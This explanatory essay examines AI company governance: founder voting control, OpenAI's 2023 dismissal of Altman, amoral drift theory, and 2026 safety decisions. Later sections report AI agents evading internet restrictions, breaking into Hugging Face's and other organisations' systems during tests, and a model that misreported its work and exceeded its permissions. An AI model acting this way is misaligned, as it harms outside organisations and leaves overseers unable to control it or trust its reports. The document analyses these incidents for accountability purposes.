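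The proposal got 3.7 per cent of the vote. Subtracting the founders' votes from the total gives an estimate of support among other shareholders, assuming the founders voted every share as the board recommended. At Meta, 503.7 million of 4,968.7 million votes supported a report on oversight of AI data usage, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Zuckerberg controls 3,418.9 million votes, which leaves 1,549.8 million for other shareholders. The votes in favour were 32.5 per cent of that remainder.

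The other estimates below use the same method. The totals for Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company.

| Company | Proposal | Official support | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Alphabet | Report on the oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 30.9% |
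| Alphabet | One vote per share | 31.1% | 78.7% |
| Meta | Report on the oversight of AI data usage | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| Meta | Assessment of how AI chatbots affect data protection | 6.6% | 21.1% |
| Meta | End to supervoting shares | 26.4% | 84.7% |

The three AI oversight and data proposals with the highest stakes for the founders' companies would have failed even if the founders' votes had not been counted, as would the proposal for a chatbot assessment.

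Most of the other shareholders did not support even these modest requests, so one vote per share would not by itself have brought more oversight of AI. They did support ending the founders' extra votes, but the founders' votes blocked that change.

Even if these proposals had passed, they would have settled little, because they only "request" action and a board can usually decline. They concerned reports and committee duties, and none would have given shareholders a say on a particular model.

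### Google's council of outsiders

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They could advise Google but not stop a product.

One of the eight members soon withdrew. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Others objected to a member who headed a drone company. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

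A council meant to reflect public opinion would need some conservatives, and the employees had good reason to ask why Google had picked James. The problem was that Google had picked every member. No voters, outside organisation or lottery had given James her seat, so she could not claim a mandate when the protest came, and Google could abolish the council as easily as it had created it.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

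When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, whose members Google never made public. The founders then negotiated for years over a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021.

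DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because they had already sold the company to Google and depended on its money and computers. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019. The founders could threaten to leave, but Google would have kept the models and the name. OpenAI set up its nonprofit and Anthropic its trust before raising most of their outside money, when investors could still accept the terms or decline to invest.

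Independence would have protected DeepMind's work from Google's commercial plans, but it would not necessarily have given the public a vote. Much would have depended on who appointed the new directors. In 2023 Google instead merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

### Appointment, veto and dismissal compared

| Company | Who appoints the directors | Who can veto a release | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
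|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together (52.7%) | Internal councils, under Google's own rules; Pichai; the board | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Zuckerberg (60.8%) | Senior executives; Zuckerberg; the board, until he replaces it | The board in law, but Zuckerberg can replace it |
| SpaceX | Musk (about 82.3%) | Musk; the board in law, but he can replace it | Class B shareholders, in practice Musk |
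| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share | The executives in charge of AI governance; Nadella; the board | The board |

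## Why OpenAI's board could not make its 2023 decision hold

OpenAI is the only leading AI company whose board has dismissed its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four directors of its nonprofit removed Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and three of the four soon lost their seats. The directors gave way because nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. No court had overturned the dismissal, and shareholders had no vote on it.

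### Six witnesses and a verdict

Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, the jury heard testimony from six people close to these events, some in person and some on video. Each had seen only part of what happened, and most had something at stake. For example, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) described Shivon Zilis's ties to Musk, and Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reported the value of Ilya Sutskever's shares.

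| Witness | Position at the time | What they knew directly | Interest in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shivon Zilis | Director when ChatGPT came out | The board's reaction to the launch | Works for Musk's company Neuralink; has four children with him |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, then interim chief executive | What Altman told her about a safety review; the mood among staff | Runs another AI company |
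| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | The directors' discussions, his own vote and his change of mind | Owns about $7 billion of OpenAI shares |
| Tasha McCauley | Director | What Altman and other executives told the board | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Helen Toner | Director | The decision and the talks that followed | Voted to dismiss Altman |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | His own conversations and the terms of his return | Defendant |

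A jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they were right to remove him.

### ChatGPT and two disputes over safety reviews

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Her ties to Musk gave her a reason to put this strongly, but as a director she knew what the board had been told.

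OpenAI's failure to tell its board about ChatGPT before the launch looks worse now than it did then. Boards do not normally approve individual products, and OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a model much like those it already sold. But directors cannot ask to delay a launch if they only learn about it afterwards, whatever their legal powers.

The other disputes concerned the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. News reports often merge two separate incidents.

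Microsoft's 2022 test of GPT-4 in India began before the joint board had reviewed the model. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman. Because Microsoft ran it, the test is good evidence that a commercial partner could bypass the review, but much weaker evidence about Altman's honesty, which would depend on what he knew and when he told the directors.

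The later dispute, in 2023, was about GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she replied, "No." She had checked his statement with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

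Her testimony supports the claim that Altman misreported legal advice, but it does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that it had, but Sutskever, who had passed the complaint on to the other directors, testified that he did not know. None of this testimony suggests that the model was dangerous.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, said a board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000, and he assumed that Molo's version of the facts was true. His point does not depend on that assumption, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive says about safety reviews have no easy way to tell which models have passed one.

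McCauley described this problem from her time on the board. She joined in 2018 thinking that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. By late 2023 she was worried about Altman's resistance to oversight, about lies and about complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

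When Molo asked Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy" and cited what the directors had said, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it, according to Gold and Delouya in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

### A case prepared in secret

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that it had not been feasible while most of the directors were friendly with Altman, but then several directors left in quick succession. That left a board of six, on which Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo could outvote Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

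Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had heard Sutskever's complaints, and at least one of them asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and sent it in a form that would later disappear. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not speak to several other people whose experiences he described. When a lawyer asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

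The directors relied heavily on one executive, Murati. She testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive. If the directors had asked her directly whether she would support his dismissal, they might have learned her position before they needed her help.

### From the dismissal to the staff letter

On Friday, 17 November, the four directors fired Altman, and nobody had the power to veto their decision. OpenAI's investors could not elect or remove the nonprofit's directors, and Altman had no supervoting shares to protect him. The board explained publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

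Brockman resigned the same day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he never got a clear explanation and called the episode "amateur city", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification. McCauley, who was not on the calls herself, testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Any employees who heard that version had only one vague sentence from the board to weigh against it. Altman's standing with his staff outweighed the directors' authority because they could dismiss him without explanation but needed the staff to accept the decision.

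The directors could choose the chief executive, but they had nobody who could get the company to follow them. They made Murati interim chief executive, and she quickly began working to bring Altman back. They replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see how things would turn out, without realising that she was the one who would decide it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. In the early hours of Monday, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly. She replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to trial evidence quoted by Fortune (2026).

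Over the weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies. Sutskever said he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner disputes this and denies having arranged the call. Practical obstacles soon ended the talks. A merger would have given the directors experienced managers who cared about safety, but OpenAI's employees could still have left.

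By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, but he signed the letter too.

### The share sale and Microsoft's offer

Many of those employees stood to make a lot of money from a share sale that OpenAI was arranging. Investors led by Thrive Capital would buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $80 billion. An earlier valuation was $29 billion, so shares worth $1 million at the old price would have sold for almost $2.8 million. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that after the dismissal, investors were backing out of such deals and considering whether to value the shares at zero. The sale to Thrive closed in February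 2024, when Altman was back in charge.

The employees therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but that does not prove they signed for the money. Murati feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and staff may have feared for their colleagues and research as well as their shares. Sutskever denied under oath that he had been worried about losing his shares. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes its account of the staff's motives as speculation.

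Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it made the threat credible by offering to take Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. Staff who signed the letter no longer had to fear unemployment. Microsoft also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and Altman had said a few months earlier that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft had its own reason to act, since its share price had fallen on news of the dismissal.

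If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they would still have controlled OpenAI's name and models, but with perhaps 70 employees, while Microsoft, the company's supplier, hired the rest. Altman's team would have kept building AI at Microsoft, where the nonprofit could not have stopped a release.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because a mission to benefit humanity does not require a particular company to survive. But destroying OpenAI would have done little for humanity if the same people had continued their work elsewhere with fewer restrictions.

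Sutskever said he supported Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and called this decision a "Hail Mary". Nobody could legally remove the directors, so Altman needed their agreement to return, which gave them some influence over what came next. D'Angelo tried to negotiate the membership of a new board, and Altman and Nadella rejected at least one version. Altman, who told the jury that the affair had been an "incredible betrayal", returned without a seat on the board. Toner and McCauley resigned, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

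### How much was the board's own fault

There is a strong case that the directors acted badly. Sutskever, who was one of them, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors had no successor who agreed with them and no explanation ready for the staff, and they misjudged how the staff would react. With two more weeks of interviews, they would have either obtained first-hand accounts of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute or learned that their evidence was weaker than they thought.

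The board's secrecy was defensible before the vote, because Altman was a director and could have tried to win over another director or call for support from investors. After the vote, it was mostly harmful. It may have protected the executives who had complained, but it left hundreds of employees to guess why Altman had been fired. A short, specific account of two or three incidents might have divided the staff. It would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the threat to the share sale, so the directors could still have lost, though more slowly.

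The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised the findings: the old board had acted within its discretion, Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and the board had removed him because of a loss of trust, not a concern about product safety. That summary came from the side that won, and it separates trust from safety too sharply. If a chief executive gives a false account of why a model can skip a safety review, directors have a safety problem even if the model is harmless.

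On paper, the board had more freedom to dismiss its chief executive than almost any other board in the industry, so it is less obvious that it was too weak. But it lacked reliable notice of launches and staff of its own to check what executives said. It could have ordered OpenAI to hold back a model only if it had known about the release in time. Its remaining option was to dismiss the chief executive, which threatened everybody's job and savings. The later Safety and Security Committee can delay a model without removing the chief executive, which gives employees far less reason to revolt.

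### Why profit wins: the theory of amoral drift

A more pessimistic explanation is that even a careful and open board would have lost. It starts from "amoral drift", a term economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced in 2017 for companies' tendency to give up their social commitments under market pressure.

Their original model concerns takeovers. Suppose a company with 10,000 equal shareholders spends money on avoiding pollution. A bidder plans to stop the spending and can therefore offer each shareholder $15 more than her shares are worth today. One shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone. But if she thinks her decision has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she feels responsible for only that fraction of the harm, or 10 cents' worth. She sells for the extra $15, and so do the others, even if most of them would have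 preferred a clean company. Managers who want to keep their jobs expect this and stop the spending themselves.

Hart and Zingales suggested several defences, including a charter that commits the company to its values, supervoting shares, and a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had such a board, and no bidder could buy control of the nonprofit.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea to AI companies, explained in December 2023 why that was not enough. Matteo Gatti's review for Jotwell sets out his argument in three steps. First, investors who could not vote out OpenAI's directors could hire its employees instead, as Microsoft offered to do, which Tallarita compares to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Second, founders could write stricter rules, but investors would then prefer competitors that were vaguer about whether profit came first,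 and the strict company would fall behind. Third, corporate governance deals with surprises by giving someone the right to decide how to respond, and that right is of little use if the surprise is an AI system that nobody can control.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders, but the danger came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company cannot do without. If ordinary shareholders had sold their shares, OpenAI would still have had its staff and computers. Employees paid only a salary might prefer a cautious company that will still exist in ten years. Owning shares makes a risky strategy more attractive to employees, because they gain a great deal if it succeeds.

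The idea of "drift" fits November 2023 better than the takeover model does, although the events took only five days and the slower changes came afterwards. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products, and that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024. Commercial pressure is a plausible cause, but a company whose chatbot had unexpectedly attracted millions of users would probably have moved towards products under any board.

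The theory also doesn't easily explain the actions of Murati and Sutskever, the two executives who knew most about the complaints. Both distrusted Altman but helped bring him back because they thought OpenAI would collapse without him. Neither said profit was their reason. Still, the company was so close to collapse partly because it depended on shares to keep its staff and on Microsoft for computers, so economic pressure could influence even people who did not care about getting richer.

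### Designs that might hold

That same weekend, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether this could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, TIME reported. Anthropic's board includes directors chosen by shareholders as well as by its trust, so a plan to dismiss the chief executive would face objections before the vote instead of after it. That might well prevent a badly prepared dismissal, but it would do much less to help a justified one succeed. Anthropic's employees and suppliers own shares too, so if the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes, they would face most of the pressures that led OpenAI's board to reverse its decision.

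The *Harvard Law Review* chapter considers changing what employees and investors stand to gain. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals over three years, and fewer if it had accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and three-year goals may not reward a researcher working on a danger that will not appear for ten years. The company could also borrow money that it must repay only if it abandons its mission. If it borrowed $1 billion this way, dropping its safety commitments would cost it $1 billion, and it could use the cash to pay staff who would otherwise want shares. But few lenders would accept those terms, and certainly not enough to finance a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

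Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, raise the opposite concern, that OpenAI and Anthropic take billions from investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice for humanity. The 2023 crisis gives this concern some support, since four people came close to wiping out most of the value of an $80 billion company. But the crisis also suggests that such people have less power than their legal documents imply, because OpenAI's directors could not change how the company behaved, even though they could perhaps have destroyed it.

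Tallarita would let companies keep experimenting. He recommends directors who have more varied views, are less close to management and spend more time on the job. But he thinks governments must take over for catastrophic risks, as Hinks (2023) reported in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'*. Toner and McCauley agreed in *The Economist* in May 2024, writing that self-regulation would end up "unenforceable" without outside oversight, because the profit incentives were so large.

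Gatti asks whether directors appointed by affected groups, perhaps with a veto over sensitive decisions, could do better. Such directors might have helped in 2023. The four directors said they were acting for humanity, but previous directors had chosen them, and nobody outside OpenAI had a reason to defend them. A director whom the public had helped to choose would have been harder to dismiss as a plotter. But that director would have had authority only over OpenAI, and Altman's team could still have left for Microsoft. Only a rule that covered both companies would still have applied to them after the move.

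## Whether governance has changed decisions about safety

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had more success than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he said nobody had pushed back.

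Kolter's testimony is the most direct public evidence linking a governing body at a leading AI company to a delayed model. He spoke under oath about events he took part in, though he had a reason to show that his committee works. He named no models, and the coalition still lacks details of when and why the committee acted. The delays may not have involved weapons or hacking, because the committee can also stop a chatbot so badly designed that it would harm people's mental health (Fortune, 2025). His mention of a "final review" suggests that at least some releases wait for the committee, which is consistent with it having the right to approve releases as well as the power to halt them.

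OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may have influenced the company's decision in July 2025 to postpone a freely downloadable model for more safety tests. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records the delay, and OpenAI released the model the following month. The timing is consistent with the SSC's involvement, but nobody has publicly connected the committee with the delay.

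It is also hard to tell how much the two requests changed. If management already wanted more time, the committee only confirmed that decision. But staff who expect the SSC to object may fix a model before the committee sees it, and Kolter's count would not include that influence.

### Six decisions from April to September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced several other decisions about dangerous models in 2026. The public accounts of the six below describe no board vote and no request from the SSC or Anthropic's trust. They name staff or executives, or just the company.

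| Date | Decision | Reason given | Cost and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos to selected partners | The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Lost sales to everyone else, no figure published; the original Mythos is still restricted |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use | Added safeguards restrict dangerous cyber, biological and chemical uses | Anthropic can sell this class of model widely |
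| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | It could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity | Limited release on 3 September |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | "Great cost and delays" to research, no figure published; the largest training run restarted on 28 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | An agent got around the limits on its internet access | Eleven days lost; training resumed without live internet access |
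| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | The model misreported its work and exceeded its permissions | One planned release lost; GPT-6.2 Astra followed |

Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for business law at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks Anthropic was able to hold Mythos back because the trust and the founders agreed. "But this was at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack," he said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. A leading company loses fewer customers by holding a model back, because they cannot buy a better one elsewhere. Anthropic's governance would face a harder test if the company were behind and needed to release a dangerous model to catch up.

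Gadinis does not describe any action by the trust. The trust's brief majority on the board began only in April, the month Anthropic restricted Mythos, and ended before Fable 5's release. The decisions to restrict Mythos and release Fable 5 therefore seem more likely to have come from the founders.

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says the company used the two weeks to test its defences and extend its monitoring, but does not mention the board. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

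Anthropic has a similar structure to OpenAI but reached the opposite conclusion. Days earlier, citing a 186-page risk report, it had argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic was spending money on the problem too. Fortune (2026) reported that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

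OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the clearest refusal to release a model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. This suggests that the internal tests worked and that somebody acted on the results.

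But a model that misleads its users is also a bad product. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI had released the previous Astra less than four weeks earlier, so its customers already had a recent model. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies groups of AI agents at City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar" that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A case in which customers loved a model but safety staff feared it would reveal more about whether governance changes decisions.

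OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documents it thinks every major training run should have. Under these guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the vetoes. Part-time directors cannot review every run, but they could approve the few largest ones.

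### What directors knew about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's first disclosure, and *Not For Private Gain*.

| Date | What staff knew or did | Directors' documented role |
|---|---|---|
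| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission | None |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the security tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" | None |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed the tests | None |
| 19–20 July | Staff found agents inside OpenAI's own systems and connected them with the attack on Hugging Face | None |
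| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The SSC oversees the review and receives regular briefings on new controls |

The directors may have known more than OpenAI has published. But it seems unlikely that they understood the danger in early July, because even the managers who handled the outage did not understand what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI admits it escalated early warnings badly. The SSC, like the board in 2023, can act only on problems it hears about.

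A veto over releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, during a test. The SSC's remit does include model development, so it could have asked which tests ran without the usual monitoring, as this one did. A director does not have to be a programmer to ask for that list, but somebody has to know that it is worth asking for. OpenAI later worked out that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

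OpenAI (2026) afterwards put the SSC in charge of overseeing a review of failures that may include the committee's own. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the models behaved, not how the directors supervised the company. Members of Congress have also complained about secrecy. Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and objected that its report had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for.

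OpenAI changed its rules so that, from August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. On 20 September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If this was a top-priority alert, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours. A board could not meet within 30 minutes, but it can have the company rehearse such a stop in advance.

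The pause that followed was more thorough. OpenAI had AI agents attack its training systems, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

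Similar accidents happened under other kinds of governance. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found four cases of its models getting into real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Models from the founder-controlled companies Google and Meta also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to AWP's *Nach Hacks*. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in security tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These counts cannot show which company's models behave worse without the number of tests per model, but they give no sign that an independent trust protects a company from such accidents.

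### The Preparedness team and hurried launches

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disputes this, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) explains that much of the dispute is about the word "disbanded", because both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

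Splitting up the work may put specialists closer to the models they assess. It could also leave nobody responsible for dangers that span more than one specialty, such as a model that uses hacking to obtain biological data. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the SSC approved the change or even heard about it beforehand. This matters because the committee depends on the people doing this work for its information.

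The reorganisation affected more than one team. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, left in July, and OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president also responsible for research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). His reason for the merger was that safety staff should influence models earlier. That is sensible, but it means the person in charge of safety also has research targets to meet.

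David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and wrote in The Atlantic that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson's and Kolter's accounts can both be true, because the SSC could have delayed two models while the company as a whole sped up. Chen's memo suggests that this is roughly what happened.

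Companies with controlling founders have also rushed releases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before publishing its model card. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, a day after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on X. Researchers at rival laboratories criticised the omission, and xAI published a model card in August. In January 2026 regulators in several countries opened investigations after Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children.

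At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether he knew about the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Musk replied, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He may have been joking, and the exchange is weak evidence about xAI's practices, but if he does not care about such documents, no director has the power to insist on them.

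OpenAI's record on documentation also has flaws. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics think the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's AI safety law. It also points out that OpenAI had promised to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the Critical level. The company classed Astra as Critical before making that update, and had to devise the safeguards as it went along.

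### Safety grades and who controls the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, has outside experts grade AI companies on safety. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the five American companies received these grades:

| Company | Grade | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Founders, with a trust that elects directors |
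| OpenAI | C+ | A nonprofit |
| Google DeepMind | C | Alphabet's two founders |
| xAI | D | Musk |
| Meta | D | Zuckerberg |

The two companies with special structures took the top two of the five places. If the grades were unrelated to governance, this would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs, so the result is suggestive at best. Google's grade weakens the pattern further. Google has neither a nonprofit nor a trust, but its grade was close to OpenAI's and well above those of the other two companies with controlling founders. The index did not grade Microsoft, the obvious example of a company with ordinary shares and no controlling founder.

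One of the index's six areas, governance and accountability, takes a company's legal structure into account, so a company with a trust may score higher partly because it has one. Comparing companies on the other five areas would be a better test of whether trusts make them safer. Even then, the experts mostly see what companies publish, so a company that writes long, frank reports will look safer than one that takes the same precautions but discloses less.

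These grades also predate the 2026 decisions and accidents. OpenAI's new structure was about a month old at the time, so the grades don't reflect how it has performed since.

### Other explanations for caution

Founders' beliefs are probably the biggest complication. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, created a trust and invested in safety research. If they did this because they feared AI, the trust and the company's good grade have the same cause, and giving Meta a similar trust might change very little. Professed concern is clearly not enough by itself, though, since Musk has warned about AI for years and his company xAI got a D.

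A better comparison is between OpenAI's decisions at different times. In June and early July 2026, its staff let the security tests run despite the warning signs. In August and September, it paused training twice and withheld a model. The SSC's legal powers were the same throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain the change. Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, but that was after the August pause and only 11 days before the incident that led to the second pause.

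OpenAI's situation had changed after a very public accident. The Senate was investigating, and on 28 September, the day OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general publicised a request for a court order to halt ChatGPT's development. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI had shown some caution before the scandal. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after finding failures that its tests had missed. Public pressure may therefore have strengthened an existing habit. The SSC may also have helped management respond well to the pressure, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

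Market position does not fully explain why companies withhold models either. Gadinis's point fits Mythos, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when, in thezvi's judgement, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead. A company that cared only about its rank might have released Astra anyway, although a less honest model might not have won back any customers.

Some of the restraint came from governments. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. *US government orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access* (gonioai, 2026), a post on an anonymous link blog, describes an order to suspend access to both models, dated three days after Fable 5's release. One blog is weak evidence for such a large claim, but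 if it is correct, the government quickly overrode one of the six decisions in the table.

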